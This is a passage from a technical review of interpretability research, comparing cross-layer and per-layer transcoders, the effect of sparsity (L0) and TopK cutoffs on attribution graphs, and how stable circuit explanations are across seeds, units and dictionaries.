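The CLT and PLTs in the Gemma comparison differ in much more than whether their latents can write across layers. The CLT, made by Hanna and Piotrowski, has about 98,000 latents per layer according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionaries. The PLTs have about 16,000. The extra width gives the CLT more room for specialised lookup latents.

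The sparsity of the PLTs also varies greatly between layers. Lange and colleagues identify them only as Gemma Scope transcoders, and Google's official collection, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*, has several for each layer. Those for layer 6 have L0s of 95, 176 and 329. Lange and colleagues link to Neuronpedia's pages for individual latents, so they most likely used its standard set, which is also used in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*. That set contains the sparsest transcoder for each layer. Neuronpedia lists an L0 of 88 for layer 4 and 41 for layer 25.

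A user of the collection, sjgerstner, in *Variation of average L0 across layers*, a discussion on Hugging Face, listed these values for all 26 layers:

| Layers | L0 per layer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 49–95 | 796 |
| 11–22 | 5–15 | 121 |
| 23–25 | 25–41 | 103 |

The first eleven layers therefore have 78% of all active latents. Someone replied in the discussion that nobody had set a different L0 target for each layer, but that the range of sparsity settings changed in later layers. They cited a sentence in the Gemma Scope technical report about different settings after layer 12, and called this explanation their interpretation. That sentence describes SAEs, and the transcoders' L0 already drops at layer 11, so the cause remains uncertain.

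Lange and colleagues suggest a much higher L0 in early layers as a warning sign of skipped steps, but these PLTs have the same imbalance even though they cannot write to later layers. The warning sign is therefore useful only when a researcher compares a CLT with PLTs trained in the same way, as in the GPT-2 experiment. However, the imbalance makes the difference in attribution more convincing, because the PLTs' influence on the output was spread evenly over the layers despite their having few active latents in the middle layers.

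The general verb latents are also less certain, because the two that Lange and colleagues steered are in layers 22 and 25, where the L0 is 15 and 41 respectively. SAEs with such a low L0 often mix correlated features, so these latents could be broader than anything the model uses. Gemma Scope 2 includes both PLTs and CLTs for two small Gemma 3 models, which would allow a closer comparison, although their L0 targets still differ.

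### Telling a shared feature from a skipped step

A CLT latent that writes to many layers may represent a feature that those layers build up together, or it may hide a step between them. To tell these apart, Lange and colleagues propose removing what one layer wrote from a later layer's input and checking whether the later layer still writes its result. If the two layers compute the feature separately, the result should remain. In the toy model it disappears, so the later layer depends on what the earlier one wrote.

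This test alone would misclassify a chain like the seven Copenhagen latents, where each layer may read a feature and write more of it. Cutting the connection weakens the later output there too, although a single latent is a reasonable summary of the chain. The researcher also has to check whether the later layer writes a new direction. Lange and colleagues treat a nearly perpendicular direction as unambiguous evidence of a separate step, but two layers can also compute unrelated things from the same input. The two checks work best together:

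| | Later layer writes the same direction | Later layer writes a new direction |
|---|---|---|
| Result survives the cut | Shared feature | Separate computations |
| Result disappears or weakens | Amplification | Skipped step |

The usual intervention on a CLT latent cannot replace these checks. Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching, in which they calculate the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers once and hold them fixed. If the "Dallas" latent writes the Texas direction itself, suppressing the latent over a range that includes the later layer also removes that direction. "Say Austin" then weakens, as expected from the graph, whether or not the model derives Texas from Dallas.

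They avoid the simpler method of adding a latent's decoder vectors layer by layer because it could count an effect twice. In the original model, a change in layer 2 may already cause the change in layer 3. A researcher could test for this by changing only what the latent writes to its first layer and letting the original MLP layers respond. If the later layer's output then changes as the CLT latent predicts, the model derives the later result from the earlier one.

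The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses iterative patching by default, which recalculates later latents after each change. This method follows the CLT's own connections, so it would not reveal a step for which the CLT has no latent. The library also allows arbitrary interventions on the underlying model, which this test requires.

Broader tests give little sign that CLTs are much less faithful than PLTs. In Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation tests, described in the previous section, CLTs and PLTs predicted the direction of the effects about equally well. PLTs had a smaller error one layer after the perturbation, but the errors of the largest PLTs grew slightly faster over several layers. These results are averages over many perturbations, so they could miss a minority of skipped steps, but they make it unlikely that CLTs discard most of a model's intermediate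 computation.

### Changing the penalty or the span

Lange and colleagues think the most promising solution is to penalize each layer's decoder separately. Using the sum of the decoder vectors' lengths, instead of the length of the joined vector, would raise the penalty for writing to nine layers from 3 units to 9. They had not trained a CLT this way, but a commenter who reported trying it on Qwen 3 said it made little difference to the spread of L0 across layers. The commenter also said it widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the coefficient $c$ inside the tanh harder to set.

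The tanh may explain the weak result. For the strongly active latent in the earlier table, the penalty for nine layers rises only from 0.995 to 1.000, because the tanh is already almost flat there. For the weakly active one, it rises from 0.29 to 0.72. Applying the tanh to each layer separately and then adding the results would fix this, since writing to nine layers would incur as much penalty as using nine latents. But it would penalize a feature that nine layers really share just as heavily, and the reason for using a CLT is to represent such features with little penalty. The commenter did not report whether the circuits became more faithful.

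Two other proposals change the loss more directly. Penalizing uneven L0 across layers would discourage a CLT from concentrating its active latents in early layers, but it could force latents into layers that compute very little. Rewarding latents whose activations follow those of neurons would tie them to each layer's computation, although single neurons are often poor units of explanation.

Reducing the general sparsity pressure might also help. With the tanh penalty, a smaller $\lambda$ shrinks the penalties for the extra latent and the extra layer by the same factor, so the shortcut keeps its relative advantage but reduces the total penalty by less. Lange and colleagues varied the penalty only in the toy model, so it is unknown whether the verb latents would appear in a denser CLT for Gemma.

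Another option is to limit how many layers ahead a latent can write, which would prevent an early latent from writing an output 20 layers later. In an 80-layer model, a full CLT needs 3,240 sets of decoder vectors, one for each pair of reading and writing layers. If latents can write only to their own layer and the next four, it needs 390. The joint report lists a similar restriction as an open question because it would save computation. A feature that persists over many layers would then need a chain of latents, which makes graphs longer. Shortcuts within the five-layer limit would still be possible, so the limit would not change the toy circuit, which has only two layers.

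## How much of a circuit depends on latents near the activation cutoff?

The distortions in the previous sections come from what a dictionary learns. Once the dictionary is trained, which latents appear in a graph also depends on the activation cutoff. A latent that narrowly misses the cutoff has zero activation and no node, just like a latent whose feature is absent. A small change in the model's activations can lift the first latent above the cutoff, and in a TopK dictionary another latent then drops out.

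### A small change that swaps two latents

Suppose a TopK dictionary with $k = 2$ has three latents with encoder scores (their values before the cutoff) of 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0, and the third score rises by 0.2:

| Latent | Score before | Activation before | Score after | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
| C | 3.0 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Raising C's score by 0.2 changed two activations by more than 3 each. With a ReLU, the same increase would only have raised C's activation from 3.0 to 3.2.

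A latent's margin is the distance between its score and the point where it would enter or leave the active set. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, defines it for TopK as

$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} p_j - \max(\theta_{k+1}, 0) & \text{if latent } j \text{ is active} \\ p_j - \max(\theta_k, 0) & \text{if it is inactive} \end{cases}$$

where $p_j$ is the latent's score and $\theta_k$ is the $k$-th largest score. The zeros are there because these dictionaries also silence negative scores. Active latents have positive margins and inactive ones negative margins. In the example, the margins before the change are 2.0 for A, 0.1 for B and −0.1 for C. For JumpReLU, the margin is the score minus the latent's own threshold. The activation still jumps at that threshold, but one latent's entry does not push another out.

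### How often an intervention changes the active set

Li measured these swaps on five public pairs of TopK SAEs. Each pair covers two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M or Pythia-160M, which are small open language models. Each SAE has 32,768 latents and a $k$ of 16 or 32. At 512 positions in ordinary text, Li set the earlier SAE's active latents to zero one at a time, ran the model's next block, and compared the later SAE's activations before and after.

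In 74–89% of cases, removing one latent changed which later latents were active. When it did, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations on average. Reducing a latent's activation by only a tenth changed which later latents were active in 19–25% of cases.

The cutoff was 6–15% of the largest score at the same position, so the swapped latents were much weaker than the strongest ones. They account for most of the change because a weak latent gains or loses its whole activation when it crosses the cutoff, while removing one earlier latent barely alters the strong latents at the next layer. For the median latent that entered or left, the activation changed 6 to 10 times as much as the score.

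The result was very different for a pair of ReLU SAEs, where removing a latent made at least one later latent cross zero in 69% of cases, but the latents that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change. The ReLU SAEs also came from a different training setup, but a gap this large is consistent with the difference between the two activation rules. A ReLU latent's activation rises gradually from zero, whereas a TopK latent's activation jumps from zero to about the cutoff value.

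### The margin graph

Researchers can also use the weights in an attribution graph to predict the effect of an intervention. They multiply the change in an earlier latent by its weight to a later one to get the predicted change in the later latent's score, $\widehat{\Delta p}$. Because the graph leaves out inactive latents, the predicted change is zero in the example above, where C is missing.

Li's alternative, the margin graph, calculates the predicted change for every later latent, including the inactive ones, and then applies the TopK rule again:

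$$\hat{z}^{\,\text{standard}} = z + P\,\widehat{\Delta p}, \qquad \hat{z}^{\,\text{margin}} = \mathrm{TopK}(p + \widehat{\Delta p})$$

Here $z$ holds the activations before the intervention, and $P$ sets the predicted change to zero for every latent that was inactive. The margin graph is exact if the output of the model's block changes linearly with the size of the intervention, because the predicted scores then equal the true scores and ranking them gives the true active set. Its only source of error is the nonlinearity of attention, normalisation and MLP neurons.

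Li divided the size of each prediction's error by the size of the true change, so 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as predicting no change. The medians were:

| SAE pair | Latent removed: standard | Latent removed: margin | Reduced by a tenth: standard | Reduced by a tenth: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3–4 | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6–7 | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
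| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The standard graph is accurate for ReLU dictionaries and for small interventions, which usually leave the active set unchanged. Its large errors come from swaps between active and inactive latents. Adding the inactive latents without ranking them again helped little. When Li compared the predicted scores with the old cutoff, the error on the first pair, pooled over interventions of different strengths, was 0.516, against 0.564 for the standard graph and 0.033 for the margin graph. The intervention also changes the other latents' scores, so the old cutoff no longer separates active latents from inactive ones.

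Researchers cannot reliably predict which latents will enter from a small margin alone. On the same pair, picking the inactive latents closest to the cutoff was right 43% of the time, and picking those with the largest predicted increase was right less than 3% of the time. Ranking latents by predicted score, which combines the margin and the predicted increase, was right 85% of the time.

The margin graph is less useful than these errors suggest, because running the model again gives the exact activations and was faster on a GPU. Rerunning the model took 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph. The margin graph also stops being more accurate than the standard graph when a researcher removes many latents together. With all 16 active latents removed on the first pair, its error was 0.670, compared with 0.631 for the standard graph.

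### Better activations, worse predictions of the output

Li then tested whether the more accurate activations also predict the model's behaviour better. The test used prompts such as "The author near the cabinets", after which the model should prefer "is" to "are". Li measured this preference as the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the two verb forms, and recorded how much an intervention at layer 3 of Pythia-70M changed it. Li then put each graph's predicted activations into layer 4 of the unmodified run, kept the SAE's reconstruction error from before the intervention, and compared the resulting change in preference with the change the intervention had caused. The test covered 4,893 interventions with a noticeable effect.

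| Activations put into layer 4 | Mean error in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus random inactive latents | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| True activations after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph's error was almost twice the standard graph's and larger than the error from predicting no change. Its mistakes about which latents were active cannot be the main reason, because using the true activations gave nearly as large an error.

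The cause is the old reconstruction error. Suppose that in the example with A, B and C, the model's vector really is the sum of all three directions, weighted by their scores, and that the directions are perpendicular. Before the change, the dictionary reconstructs A and B, and the reconstruction error contains the 3.0 units of C. Afterwards, it reconstructs A and C, and the error contains B. The test uses the new activations with the old error:

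| Direction | True amount after the change | New activations + old error | Old activations + old error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| C | 3.2 | 3.2 + 3.0 = 6.2 | 3.0 |

Using the correct activations counts C twice and leaves out B. The standard graph's prediction does not include the swap but is off by only 0.2. In the real SAEs, the change from entering and leaving latents was 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the model's residual stream, and an opposite change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess.

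The swap therefore mostly changes how the dictionary divides a vector between latents and error, while the model's own vector moves only slightly. This is a reason not to read a latent's sudden appearance in a graph as the start of a new computation. The same double counting can also occur in interventions on attribution graphs, if a researcher recalculates later latents while the error nodes stay fixed at their old values.

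The evidence about outputs comes from one pair of SAEs, one 70-million-parameter model and one grammatical task. Li planned a second task, on repeated word sequences, but left it out because the model gave the right answer the higher probability on only 44% of the trial prompts. The double counting follows from the arithmetic and should appear in other TopK SAEs, but its effect on the output could differ greatly.

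The reconstruction error matters even more over several steps. Li predicted activations two layers after an intervention by passing on only the output of the middle layer's latents. The median error was 0.884 with the standard graph's middle activations and 0.996 with the true ones, about as bad as predicting no change. Following the derivative through the model's full residual stream gave an error of 0.053. This problem should be smaller in transcoder graphs, because the residual stream bypasses each transcoder and only the MLP output has to go through latents.

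### Transferring a graph to another training seed

Two SAEs trained from different random starting points also divide the same vectors between latents in different ways. To see how much of a graph survives this, Li trained SAEs with 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 32 on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, using six seeds. Most latents had no single close counterpart in another seed, so Li wrote the directions of each latent as a weighted sum of up to 32 latents from the other seed. These sums make it possible to calculate one seed's graph from the other's. The score is

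$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the transferred graph}}{\text{squared size of the original graph}}$$

Li calculated the edges between one seed's active latents using all the latents of the other seed, active or not, and recovered 0.85 of the graph. When Li used only the latents that were active in the other seed, the score fell to 0.47. For two SAEs that started from the same point but saw the training data in a different order, it fell from 0.85 to 0.51.

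Much of what appears as an edge between active latents in one seed's graph is also present in the other seed, but partly in latents that the other graph leaves out. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%.

Li describes the lost part as lying just below the cutoff, but a tenth of the inactive latents is about 1,635, roughly 50 times the 32 active ones. Doubling $k$ would add only the nearest 32, and we can't infer how much they would recover from the result for the whole tenth. Part of the pattern is also expected, because a latent that reads nearly the same direction as an active one gets a similar score. The experiment is good evidence that two graphs can differ in their nodes and still describe much of the same computation, but weaker evidence that a slightly higher L0 would make them agree.

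### Changing k in a finished dictionary

Li varied the interventions and the seeds but not the $k$ of a finished dictionary, so the results apply only indirectly to a change in L0. An intervention changes the latents' scores and so reorders them, whereas changing $k$ keeps the scores the same and only adds or removes latents at the end of the ranking, as the raised cutoff did in the Dallas example. The error nodes then account for the resulting change in the reconstruction.

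When $k$ falls, the weakest active latents disappear first. At a cutoff of 6–15% of the largest score, such a latent needs about 7 to 17 times the weight of the strongest latent to have an equally large edge. Most losses should therefore be small, but a circuit that depends on a weak latent with a large weight would change. If the replacement model runs without error nodes, the missing latents also change the scores in later layers, which can cause swaps like those in Li's experiment.

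Average reconstruction depends little on which latents near the cutoff are active. When Balagansky and colleagues took a TopK SAE trained at $k = 64$ and replaced its ranking with a fixed threshold that gave the same average L0, the variance explained fell only from 85.8% to 85.1%. Larger disturbances do harm reconstruction. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), reconstruction worsened as random noise added to the scores before TopK selection scrambled the active set.

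Reconstruction also gets worse when $k$ is set far above its training value, probably because ordinary TopK training never uses the latents below the cutoff. Gao and colleagues reduced the problem with Multi-TopK, which trains with more than one value of $k$.

### Is the cutoff more crowded at a higher L0?

Scores usually lie closer together further down the ranking, so a higher $k$ should make swaps more frequent. It also lowers the cutoff, which makes each jump smaller. Li's results include a rough comparison on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M:

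| | Public SAEs, $k = 16$ | Li's SAEs, $k = 32$ |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a latent changes the active set | 84% | 92% |
| Share of squared change from entering and leaving latents | 77% | 79% |

Swaps were somewhat more frequent at the higher $k$ and made up about the same share of the change. The SAEs also differed in width and amount of training, so this is only weak evidence that doubling the L0 does not solve the problem.

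Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied $k$ more systematically in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small at three widths and three values of $k$, and tested whether latents stayed active when a language model paraphrased the text. They looked mainly at rare latents, which are active on 0.5–5% of inputs.

| | $k = 32$ | $k = 64$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
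| Texts with a gap below 0.01 at the cutoff | 10% | 27% | 54% |
| Rare latents still active after paraphrasing | 64.5% | 59.1% | 49.7% |

Reconstruction improved over the same range, and width barely affected the stability of rare latents. At $k = 128$, 94% of the latents nearest the cutoff dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. The 94% figure may be too high, because the score at the cutoff was often negative at large $k$ and some of these latents may never have been active. A JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2 9B showed a smaller difference, with 62% of the latents nearest their thresholds dropping out, compared with 1.5% of the farthest.

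These percentages may not hold for circuits. Huang and colleagues averaged the model's vectors over all the tokens of a text before applying the SAE, whereas a circuit uses the latents at each token. Some rare latents may also represent a particular word, and those should stop activating when a paraphrase replaces that word.

Whether a latent stays active when a text is reworded depends on how far its score moves relative to competing latents, as well as on how close it was to the cutoff. When Huang and colleagues trained an SAE to keep a wider gap at the cutoff, the share of texts with a very small gap fell from 54% to 27%, but rare latents became less stable, staying active 43% of the time instead of 58%, and the reconstruction error quadrupled. A different loss, which trained active latents to stay ranked above their nearest competitors in the paraphrase, raised stability from 47% to 56%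 on new texts without changing the gap. This loss had almost no effect on Gemma-2 9B.

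## Does the same behaviour keep the same explanation when the sparsity changes?

A direct test would be to trace one behaviour through several dictionaries that differ only in their training L0 and compare the circuits. No one appears to have published such a test. Researchers have traced the same prompts at different L0s, but they compared only the graphs' scores. Where they compared explanations, the dictionaries or units also differed in other ways. The available evidence is therefore indirect, though some of it is much closer to a direct test than the rest.

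### Four ways for two circuits to agree

Two circuits can match in their nodes, their edges, the effects they predict for interventions, or the explanation a researcher draws from them.

The usual measure for nodes is the Jaccard index, which Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use to compare circuits for different tasks:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits of 50 nodes each share 25 nodes, the index is 25/75, or 0.33. The same formula works for edges, but it is stricter because an edge matches only if the nodes at both ends do.

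Two dictionaries have no latents in common, so a researcher first has to pair them up, usually by the cosine similarity of their directions. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges SAE researchers to give priority to consistency between training runs, measures agreement with the pairwise mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). It gives every latent $d_i$ a different partner in the other dictionary, chooses the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity, and takes the average:

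$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{h} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{h} \left|\cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

where $h$ is the number of latents.

Pairing latents one to one can miss agreement between two dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that latents in a large SAE often decompose into several latents from a smaller one. For example, an "Einstein" latent decomposes into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If those three directions are perpendicular and contribute equally, "Einstein" has a similarity of 0.58 with each. It would then have no counterpart at a typical threshold of 0.7, although the three latents together reproduce it. The SAEs in that paper differed in width, but a change in L0 could have the same effect.

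Latents with the same label can write different directions, as in the "elephant" example, so to compare predictions a researcher has to define the intervention without using the latents, for example as a changed word in the prompt or a direction found with a probe. Agreement in words is the loosest of the four because it depends on how a researcher labels and groups the latents, but it is what most readers of a circuit diagram care about.

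### Transcoders trained at two L0s

The closest published comparison is a by-product of Shabalin and Piotrowski's study of how transcoder latents relate to single MLP neurons. A latent is neuron-aligned, in their definition, if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the input and output directions of the same neuron. They measured how common such latents are in several public collections, including pairs of Gemma Scope 2 transcoders with the same width (about 262,000 latents) and different L0s. These are their results for a layer two thirds of the way through each model:

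| | Gemma 3 1B, L0 of 45 | Gemma 3 1B, L0 of 148 | Gemma 3 4B, L0 of 47 | Gemma 3 4B, L0 of 154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron-aligned share of the dictionary | 5.9% | 9.1% | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Neuron-aligned share of activations | 57.9% | 57.5% | 63.8% | 66.6% |

More than tripling the transcoders' L0 barely changed the share of activations that came from neuron-aligned latents.

Two dictionaries can have a similar mixture of latents and still give different explanations. On the 4B model, the shares imply about 30 active neuron-aligned latents per token at the lower L0 and about 103 at the higher one, so most of the neuron-aligned latents active in the denser dictionary have no active counterpart in the sparser one. The figures also don't show whether the two dictionaries rely on the same neurons for the same prompt. Even if they do, two latents that each have a similarity of 0.7 with the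 same neuron would have a similarity of only about 0.49 with each other if the rest of their directions were unrelated.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built attribution graphs for 30 prompts, pruned them to various sizes and compared their replacement scores. The denser Gemma Scope 2 transcoders scored best on large graphs and about as well as the sparser ones on small graphs, which agrees with the earlier advice to train at a higher L0 and prune. They compared circuits at two training L0s, but only by how much the circuits explain. Zhuo and colleagues likewise compared their four CLTs by scores, not by the steps in the graphs.

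The missing experiment is feasible because Google DeepMind has released transcoders of equal width at two L0 targets for every layer of its Gemma 3 models. A researcher could trace the same prompt with both sets and compare the circuits in all four senses. But even two dictionaries with the same L0 are bound to give somewhat different circuits, and the researcher would need to know how different to tell which differences the change in L0 caused.

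### How much changes when only the seed changes?

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this for transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They trained pairs with $k = 64$ that differed only in their random starting point, and counted a latent as recurring if some latent in the other run had a similarity above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. Their counts imply the following rates:

| Width | Neuron-aligned latents that recur | Other latents that recur | Share of activations from recurring latents |
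|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% | 30% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% | 20% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% | 14% |

The two kinds of latent differ greatly. The last column matters more for circuits, because 70–86% of activations came from latents with no close counterpart in the other run. Two graphs for the same prompt could therefore differ in most of their nodes even if L0 stayed the same.

On the same layer, a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron-aligned latents alone reached the same value, while the other latents reached about 0.05. The pattern held in the late layers of all six transcoders tested, which covered two L0s for each of three model sizes. So the latents most likely to reappear after retraining also best match how the layer responds to small changes. The test may favour these latents somewhat, because the layer's Jacobian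 is a sum of contributions from single neurons, including any interference between features.

Latents that are not neuron-aligned are not necessarily artefacts. Transcoders had latents for common word pairs, such as "social security", that no single neuron represented cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski also acknowledge that many latents in JumpReLU transcoders recur across seeds without being neuron-aligned, but they did not study these. The low rates in the table come from TopK transcoders, in which many latents barely moved from their random starting directions. Among latents that were not neuron-aligned, the median similarity between the first and final encoder directions was 0.48, and many had a similarity above 0.8.

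To be a fair comparison, the missing experiment would therefore need different seeds at each L0. If a researcher trained two dictionaries at different L0s from the same initial weights, some latents would match simply because neither copy had moved from those weights during training.

Disagreement between seeds also depends on the L0. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on up to a billion tokens and found that about 64% of latents were stable across seeds at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$, but almost none were at $k = 256$, however long the training. A dictionary with $k = 256$ would thus share equally few latents with one at $k = 64$ and with a retrained copy of itself.

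*Position* gives a likely reason. When $k$ is too high, the dictionary can contain near-duplicates, and small differences in training determine which of them it uses, even though the reconstruction error looks acceptable. When $k$ is too low, separate runs may agree closely and still recover the features incompletely, so high agreement between seeds is not enough to justify a low L0. The mixtures that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found at low L0s come from correlations in the data, so two runs could easily learn the same mixtures.

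Agreement also varies with depth, though not always in the same direction. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared 21 training runs per layer of GPT-2 at $k = 64$. Stable latents were more common in later layers, and were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in the next layer. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared dictionaries of different widths on a model of chemical structures and found the most agreement in early layers. In those layers, more than 80% of the smaller dictionary's latents had a near-exact match in the larger one, compared with 55–65% in other layers.

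Two graphs can differ more in their nodes than in the computation they describe. In Li's experiment on transferring graphs between dictionaries trained with different seeds, most of one graph could be recovered from the other dictionary's latents, including the inactive ones. Low node overlap between graphs from dictionaries with different L0s could likewise overstate how much the computation differs.

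### Pruning leaves the mixture of units alone

Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked whether neuron-aligned latents survive pruning. In the last third of Gemma 3 4B's layers, these latents made up 56–61% of the nodes in attribution graphs, whether the graph kept 10 nodes per token or 100. The share in late layers was at least 40% for all the other transcoders tested except one, where it was about 38%.

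This experiment changed the pruning but kept the same dictionary, so it doesn't directly test the effect of training L0. Some continuity is also unavoidable, because the smaller graph consists largely of the most influential nodes of the bigger one. The steady share of neuron-aligned latents does show that they are about as influential as the others on average, because heavy pruning would have removed them disproportionately if they were less influential.

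In early layers, by contrast, neuron-aligned latents made up at most a third of the nodes, and their share fell further as pruning became tighter. The early layers of a small graph therefore rely more heavily on latents that are not neuron-aligned, which are less likely to reappear in another training run.

### Subject–verb agreement with latents and neurons

If an explanation still holds when latents are replaced with neurons, it would probably also hold when L0 changes, because latents differ more from neurons than from latents trained at another L0. Subject–verb agreement is a good case to compare because researchers have traced it using both latents and neurons. For example, a model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents".

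Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did so in Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence patterns. Some of the patterns place a second noun between the subject and the verb. For each pattern, they ranked the units by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top ones, and set all others to their average activation. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that remains:

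$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference in logits between the right and wrong verb, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every unit set to its average and 3 in the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's units set to their averages and everything else left alone, so a good circuit has a completeness near 0.

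A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, and about 100 were enough to control the model's choice. Circuits of SAE latents were no sparser. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output vector instead of the neurons inside the layer. Circuits of those coordinates had to be about 100 times as large. The rest of the gap came from the method for estimating each unit's effect.

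The behaviour therefore has a compact, sufficient circuit in either kind of unit. This doesn't establish that the neurons and the latents carry out the same steps, because faithfulness compares each circuit with the model, not with the other circuit. The node counts are also not quite comparable, because SAE circuits could include error nodes, which neuron circuits don't have. Shi and colleagues note that earlier SAE circuits for this kind of task stopped working when researchers removed the error nodes from the residual stream.

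### Greater-than with three kinds of unit

There is more detailed evidence on how GPT-2 small handles dates. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model predicts a two-digit number greater than 37. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behaviour to attention heads and MLP layers, and then to neurons inside the MLP layers. Attention head 1 in layer 9 brings information about the first year to the final token, and neurons in the MLP layers, especially layer 10, promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

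Dunefsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with transcoders. On a single prompt, their method also gave most weight to latents in layer 10 that received their input through head 1 in layer 9. They then used all 100 possible starting years to find the most relevant latents, which tended to be active for a range of starting years and to promote the years that follow. The earlier latents connected to them through that head responded to two-digit numbers, which make up only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens.

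A handful of transcoder latents recovered most of the model's performance, whereas doing so with neurons required many more. But performance fell sharply when Dunefsky and colleagues added the latent ranked 24th, which promoted all years about equally. Two researchers who chose slightly different cutoffs for circuit size could therefore disagree about whether the transcoder circuit was any better than the neurons.

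The interpretability company Goodfire used a CLT with an L0 of 79. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a graph for one prompt, with 1711 as the starting year. The most influential latents again promoted larger numbers, and some also did so for prices and percentages. Others had no obvious counterpart in the neuron account:

| | Neurons | Transcoder | CLT |
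|---|---|---|---|
| Promote later years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Response to the starting year | Threshold moves with it | Latents cover ranges of years | Often weak, sometimes limited to a single year |
| Route through head 1 of layer 9 | Found | Found | Not examined |
| Other units | – | One that promotes all years | Latents for even numbers, multiples of five and numbers ending in 2 |

The rough explanation, that the model reads the starting year and raises the scores of later years, holds across both changes of unit. The details of the mechanism are less consistent. One influential CLT latent strongly promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, while another was active only when the starting year was 11. A reader could reasonably describe the mechanism as a collection of special cases from the CLT graph, but as a general comparison from the neuron analysis.

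Part of this difference comes from the choice of prompts. A latent that is active only for 11 can enter the analysis only if the prompt contains 11, and Goodfire suggests that averaging over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The computation also seems to happen in earlier layers in the CLT circuit. If Goodfire numbered the latents layer by layer, as the one layer it states suggests, all nine described latents are in layers 7 to 9. This would fit the fact that CLT latents tend to write to later layers, although Goodfire picked the nine by hand. Nobody has repeated the analysis with a CLT at another L0, so it is unclear whether the narrow latents come from sparsity, from the single prompt or from the model.

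### Accounts that survive a change of unit

The two-step route from Dallas through Texas to Austin has held up better. The original result came from CLT latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora and colleagues looked for the same route in the neurons of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state. Changing those neurons' activations changed the model's answer. The intermediate step therefore appears in two models and two kinds of unit. Arora and colleagues knew what to look for, which made it easier to find, but the steering test could still have failed.

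Feucht and colleagues had identified 28 neurons involved in addition in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, whose responses repeat at regular intervals as the numbers increase. Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents aligned with these neurons in three public transcoders. Removing these latents' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other latents that wrote to the same directions had strong effects. This is unusually good evidence that several dictionaries can lead to the same causal claim. However, the latents could match single neurons here, which may not be possible for many other behaviours.

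When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", its neuron graph contains three neurons in layer 22 that each respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder graph contains latents that combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red. A researcher using the transcoder would say that the model represents red at this layer, while a researcher using the neurons would find no unit with that meaning, even though both could be describing the same vector.

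### How much do circuits vary with one set of units?

Li and Subramani provide baselines for overlap. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions, with 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt $i$, the circuit $C_i$ contained the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect. The task circuit $S$ contained every unit that appeared in at least half of those circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

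$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

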